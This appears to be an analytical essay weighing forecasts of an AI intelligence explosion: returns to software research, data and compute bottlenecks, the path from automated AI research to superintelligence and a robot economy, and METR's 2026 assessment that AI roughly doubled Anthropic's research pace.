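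### What this does to the estimated returns

Ho's essay makes two corrections to earlier estimates of r, the returns to software R&D, one raising r and the other lowering it. Because r is proportional to the measured growth rate of software efficiency, it roughly doubles if efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. But if some of that improvement came from larger training runs, the estimate wrongly includes gains that came from chips rather than from research. With a fixed supply of chips, those gains would mostly disappear and the relevant r would be lower.

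Forethought used Gundlach and colleagues' original figures to estimate the size of the second correction. With the actual growth in training compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If every training run had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. That roughly halves r, which would cancel the increase from Ho's faster rate of progress.

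The match is partly a coincidence, because the two corrections come from different kinds of data. Ho's tenfold rate includes better data and post-training, while Forethought's calculation mainly covers model design. Most of the 155-fold gain also comes from the Transformer. Without it, very little progress remains at that scale over eight years, so an explosion that had to rely on similar improvements would need another discovery as large as the Transformer. Ho thought the second correction mattered more and came to consider an explosion less likely, though still possible.

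Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepted that the bias exists but argued that it is probably small. The reason is that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, so they compare new algorithms with recent ones and not with a design from 2017. Davidson explained this with made-up numbers:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it uses better algorithms and 3 × 10^25 operations.
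2. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times.
3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match this smaller model, so the corrected gain is 2.5 times.

In this example the correction lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 2 would fall to about 1.5, which is still enough for an explosion, but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, which is too low. So even a bias of this size could change the answer when the original estimate is close to the threshold.

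Davidson's point matters because the Transformer may owe most of its advantage over the LSTM to scale even if only a small part of any single year's progress depends on that year's growth in training compute. But Davidson was guessing how companies measure their progress, and asked them to publish the figures that would settle the question. To produce them, a company would need to train its newest algorithms at the previous year's scale, which should cost less than the training run it has already done.

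Forethought pointed out that scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Larger training runs may open up improvements that were worthless at smaller scales, and researchers will not have had time to find them all. An explosion that began when companies could train models with 10^32 operations might therefore have many more improvements available than one that began at 10^27, and past progress at a small fixed scale would be a poor guide to its speed. This is speculative, since nobody knows what algorithms would help at 10^32, but the size of training runs when AI research is automated could matter as much as their growth afterwards.

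### Whether small experiments can find large-scale innovations

*AI 2027* assumes that AI researchers can keep finding better algorithms with the chips they have. Josephson's guest post, which came out a few weeks after the scenario, questioned this because the most valuable algorithms had taken a lot of computing power to find. Josephson and colleagues at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, reviewed several families of language models and sorted their innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at both small and large scales, and compute-dependent ones, which do little or even cause harm until the model is large.

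The group then tested some of the innovations on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, roughly a tenth of the full size. Three compute-independent techniques together made training 3.5 times as efficient. Josephson compared this with the gains of 10 to 50 times or more that other researchers had documented for compute-dependent advances, and estimated that compute-dependent advances accounted for perhaps 99% of the total improvement. Almost all of the compute-dependent advances the group found were the Transformer or variations on it.

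The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that some innovations help small models, but the only compute-dependent technique tested was multi-query attention, which is meant to save memory when a model is running. It is therefore unsurprising that the group found it did not make training more efficient. Josephson acknowledged that the classification relied on these results and other people's research instead of tests of each innovation at several scales.

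A bigger problem is that researchers can discover an innovation at small scale even if it is most useful at large scale. The researchers who invented the Transformer trained it with only about 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of a 10^26-operation run, and it was already clearly better than its rivals, though its advantage later grew. If benefits grow in a regular way, researchers can train several small models, measure the trend and predict how much a large model will benefit.

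Small experiments won't reveal every improvement. Gundlach and colleagues warned that an algorithm might perform worse than its rivals at small scales and overtake them only at larger ones, so researchers would have to look at the trend instead of the first result. Large advances such as the Transformer are also probably easier to notice early than modest improvements to the training of today's largest models.

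Davidson had earlier argued that researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed as large ones became scarcer. Josephson called this a fair point but replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more computing power than an independent researcher has. Josephson thought such medium-sized experiments could probably identify promising compute-dependent innovations without constant full-scale runs.

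This reply helps explain why large companies have an advantage, but it also weakens the objection to a software intelligence explosion. An AI company that automates its research still has all its chips and can keep running medium-sized experiments. If those experiments are usually enough, the company might find and use many scale-dependent innovations without training a model larger than its current largest.

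Josephson cited DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress with limited hardware. Its final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, compared with about 31 million on the more powerful H100 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek achieved strong performance mainly through better algorithms, and Josephson noted that the most important of these work best at scale. They evidently worked at DeepSeek's scale, so an innovation may need a large training run but not a larger one than before.

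### Better data as the main cause

Ho's other explanation for fast software progress is that most of it came from data. Ho credited Beren Millidge with the best case for this view. AI companies used to train on largely unprocessed web text, but now use carefully filtered text and synthetic data generated by other AIs. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

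In a related technique called distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one and so needs much less training of its own. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger teacher's capabilities while using 3% of the training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, and estimates of training compute usually leave that out. Distillation can therefore make software progress look very fast by reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities, without producing a model better than the best existing one, which an explosion would require.

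In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure directly how much training data and model-building recipes each contributed to training efficiency. They took public recipes and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, trained language models on different combinations using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

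Together, the gains from better data and better recipes multiply to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Better data can therefore explain why progress in this experiment exceeded the gains from better recipes, but the combined gain is still well below Ho's tenfold rate. Public data and recipes may lag behind what companies use, and the experiment did not cover post-training.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for large models. Patel and Han suggested that small models gain more from carefully filtered text because they have less room for useless information, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also thought their comparison undervalued work on the models themselves, much of which makes very large training runs possible. Without that work, a company might be unable to use all the compute it has bought.

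If data is the main cause, a fixed limit on training compute is less of an obstacle. Patel and Han cited Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data were the kind automated researchers could make by training models on different data and comparing the results. Ho similarly wondered whether AIs could cause an explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks models train on.

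The supply of web text is finite, though, and filtering the same text again will eventually stop helping. Patel and Han did not test how well synthetic data can replace web text, although they had no particular reason to think it would fail. The benefit of better data might also depend on scale. Still, capabilities had improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thought improved data explained this better than scale-dependent algorithms did.

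### The Claude models of 2026

In December, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) added in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on Twitter.

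This supports the AI Futures Project's position. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than five times as much, yet they could do far more. If outsiders have been overestimating the compute behind recent models, software has been improving faster than they thought. Large gains evidently don't require training runs to grow nearly as fast as they used to.

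Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan pointed out that this measure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which comes later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

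Reasoning training may depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before it can learn from its successes. Forethought noted that small models also level off at a much lower standard than larger ones. But a company that already has a large enough model can keep improving it with reasoning training. Lorica reported that Anthropic saw a similar problem with Pachocki's limits, which would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and might give them time to find better training methods.

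Kaplan's figures don't show that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips. A company can keep its training runs below 10^26 operations while using many more chips for experiments, and Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures also allow exceptions, because he used the word "most" when giving them. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. If the company used such models to help train smaller ones, the compute used to train the smaller models would understate the total needed to produce them.

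The statement is therefore stronger evidence against Ho's concern about training compute than against Erdil's concern about experiments. Testing both would also require Anthropic to publish how much computing power it used for research each year and how much of its progress came from algorithms it found and tested in small runs.

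## From automated researchers to superintelligence and its effects

Even if an AI company had all the chips it needed and had automated its own research, its AI would still be two steps away from transforming the world. The AI would first have to match the top experts in every kind of mental work, including law, medicine and management. That ability would then have to lead to new factories, machines and technologies. The AI Futures Project expects both steps to be quick. Erdil and Besiroglu expect them to take much longer, and some of their former colleagues at Epoch expect something in between.

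### From AI research to every other field

The AI Futures Model treats the first step, from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), as more AI research, and relies on a rough conversion from research skill to general ability. It has no separate input for data about other kinds of work. The AI Futures Project acknowledged when it released the model that the model implicitly assumes data will improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guessed that including data would delay advanced AI a bit, and partly for that reason he moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032.

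The *AI 2027* forecast allowed very little time for this step. Kokotajlo and Lifland treated it as half as large as the jump from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher. They calculated that it would take 17 to 38 years of human work, depending on whether it came before or after the rest of the final stage. With research going 250 to 2,000 times faster, that would take roughly one to four weeks.

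Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that AI could learn most other work without a great deal of data from outside AI companies. Erdil told Patel in 2025 that leading models depended on the huge amount of data that people across the economy had put on the internet over about 30 years. Many job skills have left no such record. He thought the most efficient way to create one might be to deploy AI widely and learn from the results. ChatGPT already did this on a small scale when it showed users two answers and asked which was better.

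His example of the gap between knowledge and skill was an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played the video game Pokémon Red. Claude was trained on so much text about the game that it could probably give decent advice to a player stuck in the Mount Moon cave, but when it played, it got stuck there for 48 hours. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the example is dated, but the same gap could exist in jobs that few people have written about.

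Erdil also conceded that the smallest build-out capable of starting a feedback loop could be much smaller than the world economy. But he claimed that companies would choose a broad deployment because it would be more efficient. His objection is therefore partly a prediction about how companies will act, and a company in a hurry might choose differently.

Tadepalli (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026) used the same gap to criticise the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027. The forecast relied on METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. Tadepalli pointed out that METR had studied only AI research, so its finding was not evidence about whether a lack of data from other fields would stall progress between the SAR and TED-AI. Tadepalli found a bottleneck in "fuzzy" tasks plausible, but had not thought about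 it enough to take a side.

This is a fair criticism of using METR's evidence to estimate how long the step will take, but the evidence still matters for when the step begins. If AI research is automated two years earlier than a sceptic expected, TED-AI should also come earlier, unless the sceptic thinks the rest of the economy will supply the necessary data at its own pace whatever happens inside AI companies.

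### Whether faster research would fix the shortage of data

In December 2025, Kokotajlo named two limitations of current AI as especially plausible obstacles: it needs far more data than people do, and it doesn't keep learning on the job. But he expects automated researchers to remove both. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that faster research would produce AI that learns a new job from as little data as a person needs, or less.

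For this to work, an AI that learns inefficiently must be able to do AI research. Kokotajlo compared it to the first aeroplanes, which used energy much less efficiently than birds but could carry a lot of fuel. A company could similarly spend $10 billion training AI for one job, if that job was AI research. He put a 30–40% chance on the current approach stalling within a few years, in which case he thought the missing breakthroughs might come between 2030 and 2035.

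Davidson made the most detailed version of this argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind algorithm that learned chess by playing against itself, could also learn Go. Engineers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory. Davidson therefore expects that if AI researchers invent a very efficient learning algorithm in a datacentre, it will also work on jobs elsewhere.

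Erdil had used AlphaZero to make the opposite point. He told Patel that people had tried applying it to mathematics and other fields, and it didn't work very well. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so an algorithm can play millions of games and learn from every result. Most jobs aren't like that. The Transformer is better evidence for Davidson's view, although it has needed a lot of data in each new field. Humans are the best evidence, because one way of learning lets them handle almost any job with only a few years' experience.

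Davidson did find two ways in which a lack of data would slow the explosion itself:

- AI will first match human researchers partly because it has read millions of human explanations of today's methods. When it invents something as important as the Transformer, no such body of writing will exist, and it may understand its own invention less well.
- Companies now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations or by building exercises from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples from scratch.

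Davidson argued that neither problem would stop the acceleration, because each slows early and late steps by about the same proportion. If three steps would have taken eight, four and two months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take twelve, six and three. The total rises from 14 months to 21, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

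The AI would then need to learn everyone else's work. Davidson calculated that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each job. Skills specific to one person's role would take longer, because the AI would have to follow that person like an apprentice.

But those 300 years would consist of four-month pieces. A manager who decides where to build a factory, or a doctor who treats a chronic illness, may not learn for years whether the decision was right. Old records could fill some of the gaps, but an AI that had watched only the decisions would learn to imitate people. To surpass the top experts in such jobs, it would need to know how the decisions turned out.

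Companies might also refuse to share their data. Davidson noted that businesses buying AI today want the developer to promise never to train on their data, which often sets them apart from competitors. He thought an AI company could offer them more than they could earn by keeping the data to themselves, or could train a separate AI that worked only for them. Once one company in a competitive industry agreed, he expected the others to find it hard to keep refusing. He guessed that AI would learn to do most work in such industries within a year of the explosion.

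Davidson's reply convincingly rebuts the idea that AI must spend decades working throughout the economy before it can do most jobs. It gives less support to *AI 2027*, because his four months of recording assume worldwide cooperation and are still longer than the few weeks in Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation. The reply also assumes that the software intelligence explosion has already happened. If a chip shortage stopped the explosion early, AI might never invent the efficient learning algorithm, in which case Erdil's objection would be as strong as before.

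### What counts as superintelligence

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Davidson's efficient learner might pick up any job faster than the most gifted human newcomer, yet know little about most jobs on its first day. It would not yet count as a TED-AI, but someone who cares mainly about how quickly an AI can learn might still call it superintelligent. People using these two standards would give different dates for the same machine.

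Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu whether superintelligence was a real thing. Besiroglu expected AI to become superhuman at a broad range of tasks, but considered superintelligence a coherent idea that wasn't very useful. Besiroglu argued that the economy could accelerate dramatically without any single AI that was better than people at everything, and that such an AI could change little if it were too slow or too expensive to run. Besiroglu therefore preferred to forecast AI's effects directly. Erdil added that in games like Go, the human level is just one point on a rising curve and has no special importance for the people developing the AI.

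Kokotajlo doesn't expect immediate effects either. He told Rodriguez that when AI becomes superintelligent inside a company, most people will still be doing their jobs much as they do today. A fairly ordinary economy in 2028 therefore wouldn't refute a forecast of superintelligence that year.

The disagreement about what happens next is factual. Patel relayed Kokotajlo's question about when AI would control more physical power than people do, whether or not it had invented exotic technology by then. Erdil rejected the question's assumption that AI would have a separate economy. He and Besiroglu thought AI would do much better to use existing markets and supply chains than to start again somewhere else.

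### How much more intelligence would achieve

The speed of the second step depends partly on returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves in the world as its cognitive ability rises. If returns are high, an AI somewhat smarter than the best engineers could develop new technology many times faster than they do. If returns are low, the AI would soon be delayed by the same experiments, deliveries and construction work that delay everyone else.

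In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, and Yafah Edelman, who leads its work on data and trends, described what they considered the most likely course of events up to 2040. By about 2035, AI would be able to do every cognitive task as cheaply as people, and the economy would be growing by about 10% a year. By 2038 there would be hundreds of millions of robots, or even billions. By 2040 things would go "bananas", and they didn't forecast any further.

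Sevilla and Edelman imagined replacing everyone on Earth with a copy of the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann. They guessed that the world would move perhaps twice as fast, and certainly not 100 times. One reason they gave was that there may be a limit to how cleverly an experiment can be chosen, so that after a million scientists have worked on the design, further thought adds little. They also pointed out that society doesn't give up a tenth of the economy to double its number of top researchers, as it might if such people made an enormous difference.

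That last argument has a weakness: society can't double the number of von Neumanns at any price, so its spending is poor evidence of what they would be worth. Erdil agreed with Patel that adding a million von Neumanns to the world would increase growth much more than adding a million average people.

Edelman and Sevilla considered their estimate very uncertain. They said the pace of change after 2035 would depend on three questions: how large the returns to intelligence were, how quickly companies could build robots, and how much science would gain from far more researchers. One of them first suggested that a thousandfold increase in researchers might advance science by a decade or two, then settled on closer to three years in a typical field.

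In their main story, better algorithms require growing amounts of computing power for experiments. If that turned out to be wrong, they thought that automating AI research could produce "wild superintelligence" almost at once and that *AI 2027*'s ending would look basically correct. Much of their disagreement with Kokotajlo over the physical world therefore comes from the earlier dispute about experiments.

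Their view of AI progress in mathematics turned out to be cautious. One of them would not have been very surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, within five years. A proof found with AI came in November 2026. This is evidence that AI can advance very quickly where it can check its own answers, but a mathematical proof doesn't require building anything.

Erdil and Besiroglu put more weight on building. Erdil gave the example of the light bulb. The idea of heating something until it glows was simple, but Edison had to test many filaments to find one that lasted. He then had to build power stations and lines, because few homes had electricity in 1880. Besiroglu said that nobody in 2005 had a design for the solar panels of 2025, because each improvement depended on what manufacturers had learned from making the previous panels.

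They applied the same reasoning to a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that would capture all its energy. Building one would require research, workers and machines to grow together, because neither research nor more workers and machines would be enough alone.

They still think the economy could grow very fast. Besiroglu estimated that an H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs roughly as many operations a second as a human brain. With software as good as the brain's, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and quickly pay for itself, so the economy might double in about a year. They and Kokotajlo therefore agree that the physical world could eventually change very fast, but they disagree about whether superintelligence inside one company could start that change or whether broad automation has to come first.

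### Kokotajlo's case for a rapid industrial boom

In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI builds a robot economy in about a year. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that this might begin with an AI company buying car factories, or partnering with their owners, and converting them to make robots. The company would also pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. Even people who knew nothing about construction could help, because an AI could watch through their phones and tell them where each part went. The robots, which would include mining and construction machines as well as humanoids, would help build the next factories.

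Rodriguez asked how much regulation, lobbying and people's reluctance to adopt new technology would slow this down. "Enormously," Kokotajlo answered, and said that was why it took a whole year. He and his co-authors had started from how fast the United States converted its industry during the Second World War, when car factories switched to making bombers. They then guessed that superintelligent managers could convert industry about five times faster.

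The figure of five came from differences between people. Kokotajlo argued that Elon Musk builds up industries perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, who are much better at it than the average manager. He inferred that humans are nowhere near the limit, and that a superintelligence should therefore be at least twice as fast as Musk.

This resembles the AI Futures Project's argument about research taste, and has the same problem of extending a trend among humans to AIs far more capable than them. It is also hard to know how much of Musk's speed comes from ability, because money, timing and choice of industry matter too. Wartime factories mostly made things that engineers already knew how to build, whereas in 2025 nobody could make a robot that matched a human worker. The wartime comparison therefore leaves out the work of developing one.

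When critics list obstacles, Kokotajlo replies that the wartime figures already include them. Factories in the 1940s also had to deal with shortages, untrained workers and government rules. To justify a slower forecast, he said, a critic would have to find a specific bottleneck that intelligence can't overcome. He had looked into several minerals that people had suggested and found none nearly scarce enough. This is a good answer to a general complaint that the real world is slow, but it assumes that greater intelligence shortens every delay by about the same factor, including the time that machines and materials need.

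On the Epoch podcast, Sevilla and Edelman discussed unskilled workers following instructions from AI on their phones. One thought this might greatly expand manufacturing. The other guessed it would increase robot production by perhaps 50%, because factories would still have the same number of machines for the extra workers to use.

They still expected robots to multiply quickly. At $100,000 per robot, $100 billion buys a million robots and $10 trillion buys 100 million. They thought companies could go from the first 10,000 robots to 100 million in about three years. *AI 2027* allows one year for its boom, so the two forecasts differ much less on this part of the second step than the two groups do on when work will be automated.

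### A worked example: building a chip factory

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on physical delays. Suppose a new chip factory takes four years: 24 months for planning, design and solving problems, 12 months for construction and installing the machines, and three months for each of four test batches of chips. For simplicity, each stage starts when the previous one ends.

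| Case | Thinking | Construction | Test batches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Thinking is 10 times faster | 2.4 | 12 | 12 | 26.4 |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 0.2 | 12 | 12 | 24.2 |
| It also needs only one test batch | 0.2 | 12 | 3 | 15.2 |
| Construction is also 4 times faster | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 6.2 |

Making the engineers think ten times faster nearly halves the total time. Another tenfold increase saves only about two months, and even instant thinking leaves two years of physical work. Kokotajlo's fivefold speedup would mean finishing in less than ten months, which is impossible in this example unless AI shortens both the construction and the testing.

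Intelligence might save physical time as well as thinking time. A building site that runs 40 hours a week could run all 168 with more workers or with robots, about four times as many. A factory could also test many designs in one batch instead of one after another. Sevilla and Edelman discussed this idea for experiments in general, and one of them estimated that running a million at once could make development six or seven times faster.

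But a chip factory can't install new machines until suppliers have built them. Erdil stressed that the semiconductor industry gets its equipment and materials from many places, and that doubling or tripling the whole supply chain would be very hard. If the maker of one essential machine first needed a year to expand its own factory, the fastest case in the table would take 18 months instead of six, and longer if that company's suppliers also had to expand first. Converting a car factory avoids some of this delay because the building and many of the machines already exist, which may be why Kokotajlo's example sounds more plausible than a rapid expansion of chipmaking.

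### What it would take to build a Dyson sphere

By July 2026 some at Epoch accepted more of the fast view. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho wrote that AI could quite plausibly improve very fast once it had automated AI research, or at least that the bottlenecks didn't clearly seem strong enough to prevent this. But they questioned what people concluded from it. Cotra, for example, had argued that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft approaching the speed of light within a year or two. Denain and Ho thought forecasters had put much effort into studying how capable AI might become, but very little into how difficult such technologies are to build.

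They proposed choosing one technology and defining it exactly, then stating how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what machines they control. A researcher could then estimate how long those AIs would need. The only public example they knew of was by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size in weeks.

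Kokotajlo had used biology to make a similar point. Grass doubles every few weeks and algae in hours, so he thought the laws of physics should allow a robot economy to double that fast, though not at first. Denain and Ho considered such comparisons weak evidence, because they show that some physical things can double quickly but not that factories can. Binder's design is more useful because others can check each part. But it starts with abundant robots, so it doesn't show how long it would take to get them.

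The time needed for the largest projects depends heavily on the doubling time. Sevilla and Edelman put the Sun's energy output at about 14 orders of magnitude above current world energy production, or about 47 doublings. The table shows how long a Dyson sphere would take at different steady rates of growth in energy production.

| Growth in energy production | Time to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---|
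| 3% a year | about 1,100 years |
| 30% a year | about 120 years |
| Doubling every year | 47 years |
| Doubling every four weeks | under 4 years |

Nobody has shown that the fastest rate could continue for so long. A solar farm on Earth that doubled every four weeks would run out of land long before it captured much of the Sun's energy, and any further growth would have to happen in space. One of the two podcasters expected some obstacle to slow growth, while the other thought AI could probably overcome the obstacles that came to mind.

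Denain and Ho anticipated the objection that people can't predict what a superintelligence would do. They suggested starting with AI that is easier to imagine, such as a billion TED-AIs. If those could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs surely could too. If they couldn't, the exercise would at least show which further abilities the faster forecast depends on.

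## What the acceleration measured inside AI companies shows

The later stages of a takeoff are still hypothetical, but by late 2026 AI was doing enough research for outsiders to check whether progress had sped up. The most detailed check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Five days later, the AI Futures Project cited it as the biggest reason for sharply shortening its forecasts.

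### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the team saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

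METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

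The figure depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Many of the benchmarks were also becoming too easy to measure further improvement well.

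Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the scores of unreleased internal models made it much harder to argue that there was a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He thought someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI still could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

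The 80% figure matters most for takeoff speed, and the public has the least evidence for it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

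METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

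Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, it had said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

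### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That figure follows if AI's 80% share of the twofold speedup is applied as an exponent. The speedup then splits into a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, for AI and 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for everything else. Using the measured speedup of 1.9 instead of 2 gives AI a factor of 1.67. If the 80% is instead a share of the extra progress, AI's factor is 1.8, so the choice of method makes little difference.

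METR's uncertainty about the overall speedup makes much more difference. If AI's share stays at 80%, its factor would be 1.23 for an overall speedup of 1.3 and 2.41 for a speedup of 3. If AI instead caused 60% of a doubling, its factor would be about 1.5.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI does not speed up progress by 1.7 times until about five months later. This surprised the scenario's writers. In their August 2026 forecasts, even Kokotajlo's settings, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Mowshowitz reported that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

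Unlike the multipliers in *AI 2027*, the 1.7 is for overall progress and not only for software. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling of overall progress would require. Cotra worked at METR by then but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Because of the uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra used 2 to 3.
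2. Better software comes from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no more experimental compute than its old trend implied, labour has to become more effective by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speedup is higher, perhaps 10 times.

Cotra stressed that each researcher would have to do ten days' work in a day, and that ten times as many researchers would not be enough because people in large teams get in each other's way. In an informal poll, Anthropic's employees reported a speedup of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her estimate.

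She also concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI helped much, and a plausible case that AI, rather than extra computing power, is the cause.

### The forecasts for 2027

All the authors of the AI Futures Project's update now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast the SAR:

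| Method | Forecast for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much employees say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
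| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only simulations with a speedup of 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out the further acceleration that automation might bring, so they imply an early SAR even without an intelligence explosion, if the recent pace continues. But the methods are less independent than their number suggests, because they rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. If its employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or if its recent benchmark gains exaggerate its progress, several of the dates will be too early.

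The fifth method keeps only the simulations that match a surprising result. This is a normal way to update a model, but if the model gave that result a very low probability, the model itself may be wrong. In the typical simulation it kept, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that people still had to lead the most important work. The forecast also moved later when the AI Futures Project also required simulations to show a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026. Its researchers looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

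They also cited a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. The model assumes a software-only singularity, so it can help estimate the timing of an intelligence explosion but isn't evidence that one will happen.

### Epoch's data on acceleration

Epoch had found an acceleration before METR did, and linked it to a different cause. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, examined four measures: Epoch's own index, the length of tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests, a combined mathematics score, and a coding test called WeirdML. Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

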